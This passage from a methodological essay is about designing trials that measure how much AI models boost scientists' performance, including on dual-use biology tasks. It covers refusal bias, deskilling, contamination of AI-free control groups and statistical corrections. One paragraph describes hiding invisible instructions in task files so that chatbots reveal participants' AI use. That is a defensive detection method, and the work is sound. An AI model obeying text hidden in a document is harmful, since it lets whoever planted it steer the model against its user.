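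Tasks that developers never submit are missing from both conditions, so the comparison remains fair for the tasks that are left, but tasks that developers abandon after random assignment are missing from only one condition. In an invented example, half the tasks take 4 hours without AI and 3 with it, and the other half take 12 hours without AI and 6 with it. Averaged over all the tasks, AI cuts the time from 8 hours to 4.5, or by 44%. If developers abandon half of the long tasks when AI is forbidden, the average for finished AI-free tasks drops to 6.7 hours and the apparent saving to about 33%. If they abandon all the long ones, the AI-free average is 4 hours, and AI seems to slow people down. Researchers can remove part of this bias by adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take without AI, but this doesn't correct for tasks abandoned because they proved harder than expected.

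METR's conclusion that the speed-up is understated depends on developers being roughly right about where AI helps them, but METR warns that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. A blogger's reanalysis of the public data offers some support for the conclusion. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speed-up overall, with 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted saving at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25%. TFD arrived at a speed-up of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of those observed.

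As TFD says, that figure is an illustration, because no one has data on the missing cases. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because it gave larger differences, and reported no margins of error, so the difference between 12% and 5% may be due to chance. Still, METR's explanation seems more likely than the alternative, that developers refuse to give up a tool that doesn't help them, though the size of the bias is unknown.

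### How refusal changes an uplift estimate

A laboratory trial usually sets the task itself, so scientists can't withhold the ones they dread. They can still decline to take part. The invented biologists from the earlier example gain 26 points on average from the study model, compared with having AI withdrawn. Suppose that 60% of them accept random assignment and would gain 18 points, while 40% refuse and would gain 38. The average over everyone is

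0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 38 = 26

but the trial only includes people who accept, so it gives 18. The shortfall equals the share who refuse multiplied by the difference in gain between the two groups, here 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 18 without moving it towards 26.

Refusals can also make a trial overestimate uplift. A senior biologist may refuse because she is busy, dislikes being tested or has no interest in AI, and she may have less to gain from AI than the people who accept. METR's developers refused specifically because they didn't want to work without AI, so METR could guess the direction of the bias. If scientists refuse for a mixture of reasons, nobody can infer the direction from the refusal rate alone.

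If people who use AI intensively and well refuse to work without it, the trial loses them. How much this matters depends on the question the trial is meant to answer. Someone assessing what a capable malicious scientist could do with a model probably cares most about these users.

### Lost practice in a hospital

People who agree to work without AI may still perform worse than if they had never used it. In the invented example, this difference was the 6-point gap between P and W. A trial of habitual users can't measure P, but a hospital that introduces AI on a known date has records from before then.

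*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used such records from four Polish centres that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021. Once introduced, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of examinations done without the software, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and in 25.3% of those done with it.

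These figures fit the formula that linked the comparisons in the invented example, if the earlier rate stands in for P:

N − W = (N − P) + (P − W)

2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0

Detection with the software was 2.9 points higher than the same doctors achieved on days without AI, but 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived. Neither difference is statistically significant, so they don't establish that the software helped or harmed. But they show how a withdrawal control could make a tool look useful even when people performed no better with it than before anyone had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this may have happened in randomised trials of such software, where control groups assumed to show normal performance may already have lost some skill.

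The decline may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for other patients, and the number of examinations at these centres rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could have lowered the detection rate without any loss of skill. Adjusting for patients' age and sex left the result much the same, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped test the effect of workload. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, which often happens by chance after an unusually good period.

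Other doctors disputed what the drop meant. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may be reallocating their skill. With software looking for polyps, doctors could give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommended regular practice with AI off. Whether doctors lose skill or reallocate it matters less for an uplift trial than for a hospital, because a control participant who has stopped practising a task will do it worse even if she has improved at another. In reply to this and other letters, the original team described its study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

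In the Norwegian study, unlike the Polish one, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unassisted detection after the software was removed. They collected 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors in three phases. Among the experienced doctors, the detection rate was 28.3% before they had used the software and 27.2% after it was removed. The researchers think timing may explain the difference between the studies. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when they did their unassisted examinations, but the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so any loss may have faded.

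But the two results are closer than the headlines imply. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The studies also counted different things, since the Norwegian registry records polyps of at least 5 mm instead of confirmed adenomas.

A third group, Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their unassisted detection did not decline after the software was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues caution, however, that doctors may improve through experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. It is plausible that AI lowers doctors' unassisted performance, at least while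 they are still using it, but the evidence is thin.

The finding about Polish doctors applies only partly to biology. Finding polyps takes constant visual attention, and the software alerts the doctor when needed. Reading microscope images for hours is similar. Planning an experiment is much less similar, because a scientist has time to think, can look things up and mostly uses AI for information and reasoning. Hands-on lab skills should suffer least, since a chatbot can't do the pipetting and scientists use AI less for collecting data than for writing. But the Polish doctors had used the software for about three months, while many scientists have used chatbots for years.

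### Skills that people never learned

A daily user asked to work without AI may also lack skills that she would have learned if she hadn't been using it. Shen and Tamkin tested this at Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used a particular Python library. They all completed two short tasks with the library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this difference as 17%, and Anthropic equates it to nearly two letter grades. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

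Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns of use. Participants who handed over the coding or debugging averaged below 40%, while those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged at least 65%. Each pattern covers only two to seven people, who chose how to work, so those who scored higher may have been more interested in learning. But the results are consistent with Yao's distinction between using AI in place of practice and using it to practise better.

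In laboratory science, the closest parallel to this experiment is a biologist learning an unfamiliar data-analysis method with a chatbot's help. It provides little evidence about someone who learned the method ten years ago, because Shen and Tamkin measured learning over about an hour, not the loss of old skills. The effect of working without AI in a trial may therefore depend on age. Scientists who trained before 2023 learned to do the work without chatbots and may only be out of practice, while recent PhDs may never have done some parts of it unaided.

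Liu and colleagues found that even a few minutes of AI use can worsen people's unaided work immediately afterwards. In randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total, some people had an AI assistant for a series of problems and then lost it without warning, while others worked unaided throughout. In the largest experiment, on fractions, people who had lost the AI solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for those who never had it. The harm was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65%. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the controls. A smaller experiment found a larger gap in problems solved, and people who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%. Uneven exclusions between the groups may have exaggerated both differences.

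Payment in these experiments didn't depend on correct answers, and participants could skip a problem without penalty, so much of the effect could reflect lower motivation. Lower motivation should affect a tired scientist doing an unpaid online task more than one who has agreed to a day's paid work and knows that graders will read her plan.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) did pay for performance, and got a different result. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, half of them with an AI assistant, and then asked everyone follow-up questions without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than the controls, and those with less education did slightly better. Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, those who put sustained effort into the task did much better on the follow-up.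 But the follow-up asked about the same problem, so people could benefit from remembering a good AI-written answer, and it didn't test whether they could solve a new problem alone.

None of these experiments tested working biologists after years of AI use, so no one can subtract their figures from a laboratory result. They do justify treating the penalty as a real possibility that probably varies with the skill, the person's habits and the incentive to try. In the invented example, the total effect of AI compared with never having used it is 20 points. Refusal lowers the trial's estimate by 8 points and lost practice raises it by 6, so the trial would give 18, which is close to the total effect only because the two errors nearly cancel. A team that fixed the refusal problem alone would report 26, which is further from the total effect.

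### Making AI-free work acceptable

Higher pay is the obvious response to refusal, and METR lists it among the changes it may make. It should help with people who see AI-free work as a nuisance, but it may do less for scientists who refuse because they are short of time or would be embarrassed to perform badly in front of graders. Everyone should get the same offer before random assignment, because extra pay for the AI-free group alone could make that group try harder and reduce the measured uplift.

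Shorter sessions make it easier to agree, and METR is considering them too. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat $150 for a session of at most 75 minutes. They sent the study to 58 people and 53 finished it, although these were crowd workers who had signed up for such jobs. A biologist who would refuse to go without AI for a month might accept one day. But she would then have no time to get used to working without it, so a short session may reduce refusals while making the effect of lost practice worse. It also can't cover laboratory work that takes weeks.

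Giving everyone the same fixed task prevents participants from keeping their hardest work out of the trial. It also makes unfinished work easier to handle. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, four of the 26 people without AI did not finish the second task in time, while everyone with AI did. In a pass-or-fail trial, researchers can count an unfinished task as a fail and keep everyone in the analysis. That is reasonable if people ran out of time or couldn't do the task, but if they quit because they resented being without AI, the fail reflects their mood. Researchers should therefore record why each person stopped.

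METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, instead of randomizing each task separately. METR says this would reduce selection bias in tasks but increase it in people, and make effects harder to detect. Laboratory trials that assign people to arms already work this way, so their main selection problem is refusal by individuals.

### Practice periods and crossover designs

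A practice period gives participants time to recover old habits before the test. They might spend two weeks doing related work without AI, with access to the reference tools and colleagues they relied on before. This is meant to move W closer to P, but nobody knows how long that takes. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian study showed no detectable loss after the software was gone, but their examinations from that period came, on average, about four months after those with it, so the result doesn't show that two weeks would be enough.

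Both arms should do the practice work, because otherwise the controls get extra training in the subject. A short test at the start and end of the practice period would show whether people were still improving. If they were, the trial's own test has come too early. But a long practice period is a bigger commitment for participants than the trial itself, and will drive away some of the people whom higher pay and short sessions were meant to attract. It also gives those who stay more time to break the rule against using AI.

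In a crossover design, each scientist does one task with AI and another without it, in random order. Scientists may find the AI-free part easier to accept because everyone also gets to use AI. Researchers compare each person's results with and without AI, so they need fewer participants. If results vary equally in both conditions, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a two-arm trial, where ρ is the correlation between a person's two results. If ρ is 0.5, 30 people can replace 120, although each does twice as much work. The two tasks have to be equally hard, or researchers have to randomise which task each person does with AI.

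The weakness is carry-over, meaning that the first session changes performance in the second. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that people pass 34% of AI-free tasks when these come first but only 28% just after a session with AI, because they have become less persistent. Their pass rate with AI is 60% in either order. The AI-free average is then 31%, and the measured uplift is 29 points instead of 26. If people instead learn something from the AI and pass 42% of AI-free tasks afterward, the AI-free average is 38% and the measured uplift falls to 22 points.

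Researchers can look for carry-over by comparing AI-free results between the people who started with AI and those who started without it. Because this compares two separate groups, a crossover small enough to be cheap will often be too small to detect the difference. Researchers can instead analyze only the first session, but that gives up most of the saving from using a crossover. A gap of a few weeks between sessions helps if the carry-over fades, although daily users will presumably go back to AI during the gap unless the researchers forbid it.

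Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials to find out whether AI erodes skill. Such trials would have to avoid a problem in their own data. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without the software, and if using it on Monday dulled their attention on Tuesday, Tuesday's result is a poor estimate of how they would work without it. Fixing the order doesn't solve this, because the effect of AI then can't be separated from other changes over time, such as growing experience. A crossover with a random order and a long gap removes only the carry-over between sessions, and habitual users still start the trial after years of using AI.

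### Accounting for people who refuse

Some scientists will say no however good the offer is, so researchers should record how many people they approached, how many declined at each stage and why. The questionnaire on AI use should come before any mention of working without it, so that people who later refuse have already answered it. Researchers can also ask everyone how much they expect AI to help with the task. The answers may be unreliable as measures of uplift, but they can show whether those who refuse expect more from AI than those who accept.

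Refusers may be happy to do the task with AI, and an extra session for them costs little to run and lowers the upper limit on their possible uplift. In the invented case, the 60% who accept gain 18 points. Without the extra session, the average for everyone could in principle be as high as 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 100, or about 51 points. Suppose the refusers do the task with AI and 65% pass. Their pass rate without AI can't be below zero, so their uplift can't exceed 65 points, and the upper limit for everyone falls to about 37. If it is also fair to assume that refusers gain at least as much as accepters, the average lies between 18 and 37, before allowing for sampling error. The true value of 26 is inside that range. If the decision would be the same at 18 and at 37, a better estimate isn't needed.

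Reweighting is meant to produce a single corrected figure. Researchers estimate uplift separately for each type of user, then average the estimates, weighting each by that type's share of the population rather than its share of the trial. Suppose half of the hypothetical biologists are daily users and half are occasional users. Only 40% of the daily users agree to take part, compared with 80% of the occasional users, so the trial has twice as many occasional users as daily users.

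| | Daily users | Occasional users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Share who accept | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Gain among those who accept | 28 points | 13 points | 18 points |
| Gain among those who refuse | 44 points | 20 points | 38 points |
| True average gain | 37.6 points | 14.4 points | 26 points |

Giving the two types equal weight raises the estimate from 18 to 20.5 points, the average of 28 and 13. That recovers less than a third of the missing 8 points. Reweighting can't recover the rest because refusers gain more than accepters even at the same level of use, and the trial has no AI-free results from refusers. Better questions about tasks, agents and habits would divide people into finer groups and might recover more. But reweighting gives the right answer only if, among people with similar questionnaire answers, the decision to refuse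 is unrelated to how much AI helps them, and METR's developers said they held tasks back because of how much AI helped.

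## Keeping AI out of the control arm

Scientists in a withdrawal arm have agreed to work without AI, but many still carry phones with chatbots, and some will use AI without meaning to. Trial staff have to block as much access to AI as they can and then find out how often controls used it anyway.

### How AI reaches a control participant

| Route | Example | Usual countermeasure | What still gets through |
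|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts and phones | A control asks a chatbot about a failed step during a coffee break | Study phones, and no personal devices in the workroom | Anything she does outside the room |
| AI summaries in search results | She looks up a method and reads the AI answer above the links | Filters that remove the summaries | New features that the filter doesn't recognise |
| AI inside laboratory and office software | Her code editor completes an analysis script | Study computers with these features switched off | Features that arrive with an update |
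| AI-written web pages | She follows a troubleshooting guide that a chatbot wrote | An archived copy of the web | Little, but the archive also lacks recent papers |
| Colleagues | A labmate passes on a chatbot's suggestion | Separate rooms and blocked messaging | Conversations after work |
| Work at home | She plans the next day's experiment with AI | A ban on homework | Anything she doesn't admit |

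Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination, in which controls use AI themselves, from spillover, in which AI influences them through other people. Reading an AI summary above search results counts as contamination, even if the scientist didn't ask for the summary. If a scientist's only exposure is a tip that a labmate got from a chatbot, that is spillover, and she can truthfully say that she never used AI.

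Both arms can read AI-written web pages without breaking a rule, so these pages fit neither description well. They belong in a comparison with today's internet but not in one with a world without AI.

If a control participant gets AI help through a labmate in the AI arm, the participant's result depends partly on who else received the AI, which breaks one of the conditions for a valid comparison. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they prevent this by scheduling the arms at different times or by recruiting from many places so that few participants meet. Neither measure helps if the labmate isn't in the trial.

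### The Active Site trial

The best-documented attempt to close these routes comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025, and worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled a demanding virology procedure. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

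Controls worked on laptops and phones that the trial supplied. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every AI tool the team knew of, including the summaries in search results. Controls could read Reddit but not use its AI feature, Reddit Answers. To prevent outside help, the team also barred them from posting on forums and blocked email and messaging apps. The two arms worked in separate spaces, and neither could study the tasks' subject matter between sessions. Software recorded which applications and websites people used.

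Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five controls (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9). The AI arm had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

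In an exit survey, Hong and colleagues asked the 76 controls whether they had ever used an AI tool during the study. Sixty-five said never, two said once, two said occasionally (in no more than a quarter of sessions), and seven didn't answer. So four controls, or about 5%, admitted some use. If all seven who didn't answer had also used AI, the figure would be 14%. The conclusions stayed the same without the four who admitted using AI.

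The survey may have missed some AI use. Its question literally covers use for any purpose over eight weeks, and it would be surprising if 65 people, most of them students, had avoided chatbots all summer. They probably took it to mean use for the study tasks, but some may not have answered honestly. The controls' temptation to use AI also seems to have grown. All participants had taken a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned, and between the second and eighth weeks controls became significantly more convinced that AI would have helped them.

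Even so, contamination does not explain the main result well. The team had planned for a difference of 21.6 points between the arms. If 11 of the 76 controls had used AI and gained as much from it as the AI arm, the measured difference would have shrunk by about 3 points. The bigger problem was that so few people in either arm finished the core tasks.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) relied much more on trust. The study, by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten of them, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, typically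 did one coding task each.

Participants without AI could still search the internet, but had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. The study's platform logged every request to the AI models it hosted, but Zhang and colleagues accept that they can't rule out AI use elsewhere. They argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were in-person staff paid by the hour with no performance bonus.

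| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries in search | Firewalls blocked them | Controls had to choose the "Web" tab |
| Other AI tools | Blocked on study devices and the network | Forbidden |
| Monitoring | Software tracked applications and websites | Logs of AI use on the study's platform |
| Help from other people | Read-only forums, no messaging, separate spaces | Participants agreed not to share questions outside the study |
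| Pay | Hourly, plus a bonus for completing the protocol | Hourly, without performance incentives, for most people on written tasks |
| Evidence on hidden use | Exit survey of controls | None for AI use off the platform |

Hourly pay removes the motive to cheat to finish sooner, but people also use AI because the work is tedious or they want to look competent to their employer. Zhang and colleagues' argument about pay also doesn't cover the 47 people who did the coding tasks. Participants had to write a short reflection after each task, and one of the optional prompts for tasks without AI was about which obstacles they suspected AI might have helped them overcome. That may have reminded some participants what they were missing. A few people also found the exact questions from two public test sets online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one set early and, for the other, asked participants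 not to look at the answers.

These weaknesses would matter more if the study had found no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. If some controls secretly used AI and benefited, the true difference was larger. Loose control rules are therefore tolerable when the measured uplift is large and the question is whether AI helps at all. A developer who claims that a model adds little needs evidence more like Active Site's.

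### Experts in their own laboratories

Both teams set the tasks and controlled the computers or platform people used. A trial that follows experts for weeks in their own laboratories does neither, and each of Active Site's measures becomes harder to impose.

A working virologist can't easily switch to a study laptop, because her own computer holds her data, her scripts and the licensed software that runs her instruments. Her employer's network also serves colleagues outside the trial, so researchers can't block AI on it. Blocking her email for eight weeks would stop her from ordering supplies or supervising students. A ban on studying the trial's subject between sessions makes little sense when that subject is also her job. Monitoring software would record unpublished results and other people's messages, so her employer's lawyers may refuse it.

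Experts may also break the rule without realising it. Unlike a novice who starts with an empty laptop, a scientist may use an editor, reference manager and literature database with AI features that she no longer notices. She also can't tell from a "no AI" rule whether she may use a translation tool or a protein-structure predictor. The trial's staff need to list the permitted tools by name, go through each participant's software with her before the start, and check it again after updates.

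Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and control. Short, tightly supervised studies keep AI out but may not reflect real work, while longer studies in ordinary workplaces are more realistic but more exposed to contamination and spillover. Scientists use AI more for reading and writing than for bench work, so one compromise is to have participants plan the experiment and analyse the results at a supervised site and do the bench work in their own laboratories. This removes the most tempting opportunities to use AI during planning and analysis, but control participants could still ask a chatbot why an experiment failed during the bench work.

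Researchers can also randomise whole laboratories, so that nobody works beside a member of the other arm. This needs more participants, because people in the same laboratory tend to get similar results and each extra person adds less information. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of participants per laboratory and r measures how similar their results are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. With invented values of five people per laboratory and r = 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so a trial that needed 60 people per arm would need 108. Recruiting one scientist from each laboratory avoids this cost and prevents spillover between the arms, but her labmates will go on using AI around her.

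### How common hidden use is among online workers

Researchers have studied secret AI use most closely among people who answer surveys online for pay. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a series of surveys with 250 participants in total. The share of answers written with AI's help ranged from under 10% on the platform Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking participants not to use AI and blocking copying and pasting reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the quality of the data, so a trial that discourages cheating may still have controls who make little effort.

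Researchers who use such platforms don't always notice AI-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era? (2026)* surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from online workers, and only 44 had seen answers they thought AI had written. The proportion was 60% among those with more than five years' experience and lower among those with one to two years. More experienced researchers may be better at spotting AI, or may have run more studies.

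These rates don't transfer directly to scientists. Online workers are mostly anonymous to the researcher and earn more by finishing faster, while an expert recruit has given her name and may know the people running the trial. The gap between the two platforms suggests that recruitment and working conditions affect the rate a great deal, so a team can't assume a low rate among experts working unsupervised at home just because Active Site found one among people it supervised in a laboratory.

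### Detecting hidden use

Logs are the easiest check, but they cover only the systems they run on. Active Site's monitoring software could record what controls did on study laptops, where firewalls already blocked AI. Anyone who cheated probably did so on a personal phone or at home, so the trial still needed a survey. Screen recordings have the same limit and take far longer to review. Recording every control in every session would have produced nearly 12,000 hours of video. Staff could watch a random sample, or only the sessions in which someone suddenly made progress, but choosing by progress would make successful controls look more suspicious than unsuccessful ones.

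Written answers can also hint at AI use. Among the 44 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* who had noticed AI-written answers, 64% mentioned an AI-like style and 32% mentioned close similarity between different workers' answers. Some warned that careful prompting can make AI text hard to tell from human writing. Zhang and colleagues found that AI access made participants' answers about 38 words longer on average and raised the share containing step-by-step lists by 22 percentage points. These differences are clear between groups but are weak evidence that any one person used AI, since many scientists write in lists anyway.

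Software that detects AI-written text has the same problem. In an invented example, 20 of 200 controls secretly use AI, and a detector flags 80% of AI-assisted texts and 5% of the others. It would flag 16 of the 20 users and 9 of the 180 people who kept to the rule. If only four controls had used AI, it would flag roughly 13 people, about 10 of whom had not used it. Excluding everyone flagged would remove controls who kept to the rule and still leave some users in the trial.

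A detector is more useful for estimating how many controls used AI. If f is the share of texts it flags, s the share of AI-assisted texts it catches and q the share of other texts it wrongly flags, the estimated share of users is

(f − q) / (s − q)

In the first example, the detector flags 25 of 200 texts, so f = 0.125 and the estimate is 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%, which is correct. But the method only works if s and q are accurate for the trial's texts. A detector's published error rates may not hold for technical plans, or for scientists writing in a second language. The researchers could measure q on texts that scientists write under supervision and s on texts written with the study model. Even then, a control who asks a chatbot which method to choose and then writes the plan herself may leave no trace of AI use in the text.

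Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and designing some instructions and questions to catch AI use. Keystrokes can show whether an answer was typed with false starts and corrections or appeared in one block. Researchers might also hide an instruction in the task file, in invisible text, for chatbots to mention an irrelevant word. Both methods mainly catch people who paste text, and are unlikely to catch a scientist who describes her problem in her own words to a chatbot on her phone. Hidden instructions may also annoy experts who discover them.

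The main alternative is to ask participants directly whether they used AI. Practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that trials offer an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 9 said workers had told them about using AI, so some people are willing to admit it. Trial staff should ask only after paying everyone, because control participants who fear losing a bonus have a reason to deny using AI. They should ask separately about search summaries, AI features in software, tips from colleagues and work at home, and about which part of the task each one affected. A single yes-or-no question would miss these details, which researchers need to estimate how much the AI helped.

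An amnesty still depends on honesty. Most people who denied using AI in Liu and colleagues' experiment had told the truth, but they had permission to use it and nothing to hide. Survey researchers have methods for questions that people are reluctant to answer. In one version of randomised response, each control privately rolls a die. She must say "yes" if she rolls a 1 and "no" if she rolls a 6, and otherwise answers truthfully whether she used AI. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but the researchers know that a sixth of people should say yes because of the die and that two-thirds should answer truthfully. If y is the share who say yes, the share who used AI is

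(y − 1/6) / (2/3)

If 14 of 60 controls say yes, the estimate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The margin would be about 8 points for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. A list experiment is even less precise. Half the controls see four harmless statements, the other half see the same four plus "I used AI", and everyone reports only how many are true. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who used AI. With 30 people in each half and counts that typically vary by one statement between people, the margin is about 50 points. These methods suit online studies with thousands of participants but are of little use in a trial with 60 expert controls.

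### Paying for effort without rewarding cheating

Paskov and colleagues point out that incentives meant to reproduce real-world motivation can also motivate controls to cheat. But removing the incentives can leave controls poorly motivated, which can inflate the measured uplift, particularly if participants in the AI arm can let the model do part of the work.

In the earlier invented example, motivated biologists pass 60% of the time with the study model and 34% of the time with AI withdrawn, an uplift of 26 points. Suppose that without a bonus the AI arm drops to 58% and the controls to 30%. The measured uplift is then 28 points, 2 too many. With a bonus, everyone tries hard, but if 20% of the controls secretly use AI and do as well as the AI arm, the controls' pass rate rises to about 39% and the measured uplift falls to 21 points. In this example, the bonus gives the more accurate answer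 only if fewer than about 8% of controls cheat, which may be achievable at a supervised site but is uncertain when experts work at home.

Several practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that incentives should encourage people to follow the rules, instead of leaving everything to monitoring. Active Site paid its bonus for completing the protocol, which gave people a reason to stay for eight weeks without directly rewarding them for passing a task. A trial of experts could pay for attendance and careful notes, and offer a performance bonus only for the supervised part of the task. Ranking controls only against other controls would keep them from feeling they had to compete with people who have AI, but it would still reward cheating, since a control who secretly used AI would be more likely to finish near the top.

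A senior scientist may also care more about her reputation than about money. If she thinks colleagues will learn that she failed a task in her own field, she has a reason to use AI even if she is paid a flat fee. Researchers can reduce this pressure by keeping names from the graders and promising not to report individual results to employers. They can also tell participants beforehand that they expect many people to fail without AI, as long as both arms hear the same message and it doesn't lead controls to give up early.

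## Correcting the estimate when controls used AI

However carefully a trial blocks AI, some controls will turn out to have used it, and the researchers must decide what to do with their results. The invented biologists from the earlier example pass the planning task 60% of the time with the study model, 52% with their usual tools and 34% with AI withdrawn, so the true gap between the study model and withdrawal is 26 points. If 30% of the withdrawal controls secretly use their usual tools, the control arm's pass rate becomes

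0.7 × 34 + 0.3 × 52 = 39.4%

and the trial shows an uplift of 20.6 points instead of 26. "Cheaters" is a convenient name for these controls, although in a real trial some would have used AI by accident.

### Why dropping the cheaters doesn't work

The 20.6 points are the intention-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone assigned to the AI arm with everyone assigned to the control arm, whatever they did. A per-protocol estimate leaves out people who broke the rules, so here it compares the AI arm with only the controls who stayed off AI. An as-treated estimate ignores the assignment and compares everyone who used AI, including controls who broke the rules, with everyone who didn't.

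Random assignment made the two complete arms comparable, but removing controls who cheated by using AI undoes this. Practitioners suggested versions of this approach to Paskov and colleagues, such as removing controls whom monitoring catches or who confess in an amnesty. About 30% of the people in the AI arm would also have cheated if they had been controls. Researchers can't identify and remove them, because people in the AI arm never had a reason to cheat.

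The size of the error depends on how well the controls who cheat would have done without AI. The invented cases below vary only this. In all of them, the true uplift is 26 points, everyone passes 60% of the time with the study model, and cheaters pass 52% of the time with their own tools.

| Who cheats | Pass rate without AI: cheaters | Pass rate without AI: others | Intention-to-treat | Per-protocol | As-treated |
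|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker scientists | 20% | 40% | 16.4 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| A random 30% | 34% | 34% | 20.6 | 26.0 | 24.2 |
| Stronger scientists | 48% | 28% | 24.8 | 32.0 | 30.2 |

The per-protocol estimate, which excludes controls who used AI, is correct only if those controls would have done as well without AI as the others. If scientists use AI because they are stuck, the remaining controls are the more able ones and the estimated uplift is too small. The estimate is too large if the most resourceful scientists use AI, because the remaining controls are then weaker. Researchers can adjust for seniority and earlier AI use, but they can't use a recruitment questionnaire to identify who will get stuck during the trial.

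The intention-to-treat estimate is also wrong in all three cases, but if the AI helps, the estimate is always too low, because secret AI use by controls shrinks the gap between the groups. That makes it the safer figure to report first. A per-protocol estimate can serve as a check, as it did in the Active Site trial.

### Dividing by the difference in AI use

The instrumental-variable estimate leaves everyone in their assigned arm and then scales up the result to allow for cheating. Its simplest form, the Wald estimate, is

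(pass rate in AI arm − pass rate in control arm) / (share using AI in AI arm − share using AI in control arm)

The random assignment is the "instrument", meaning something that changes whether people use AI and affects their performance only through that change. The same calculation works for trials that randomly encourage some people to use AI rather than forbidding others from using it.

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, worked out what this ratio measures by sorting people according to what they would do in each arm:

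- Compliers use AI only if the trial assigns them to it.
- Always-takers use AI in either arm.
- Never-takers use AI in neither arm.
- Defiers use AI only if the trial assigns them to work without it.

Researchers usually can't tell which type a participant is, since a control who stays off AI could be a complier or a never-taker. They can still work out what each type adds to the difference between the arms. Assignment doesn't change whether always-takers and never-takers use AI, so if it has no other effect on their results, they add nothing. If there are also no defiers, the whole difference comes from compliers:

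intention-to-treat estimate = share of compliers × average gain among compliers

The difference in AI use between the arms equals the share of compliers, because only their use depends on the arm they are in. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in AI use gives the compliers' average gain. In an example from EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, an intention-to-treat effect of 40 with 80% compliers gives 40 / 0.8 = 50. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called this gain the local average treatment effect. It is local because it covers only the people whose behaviour the assignment changes. In an uplift trial, it leaves out the scientists who would use AI regardless of what they had promised.

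The method needs five assumptions, and contaminated uplift trials put most of them under strain.

| Assumption | Meaning in an uplift trial | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
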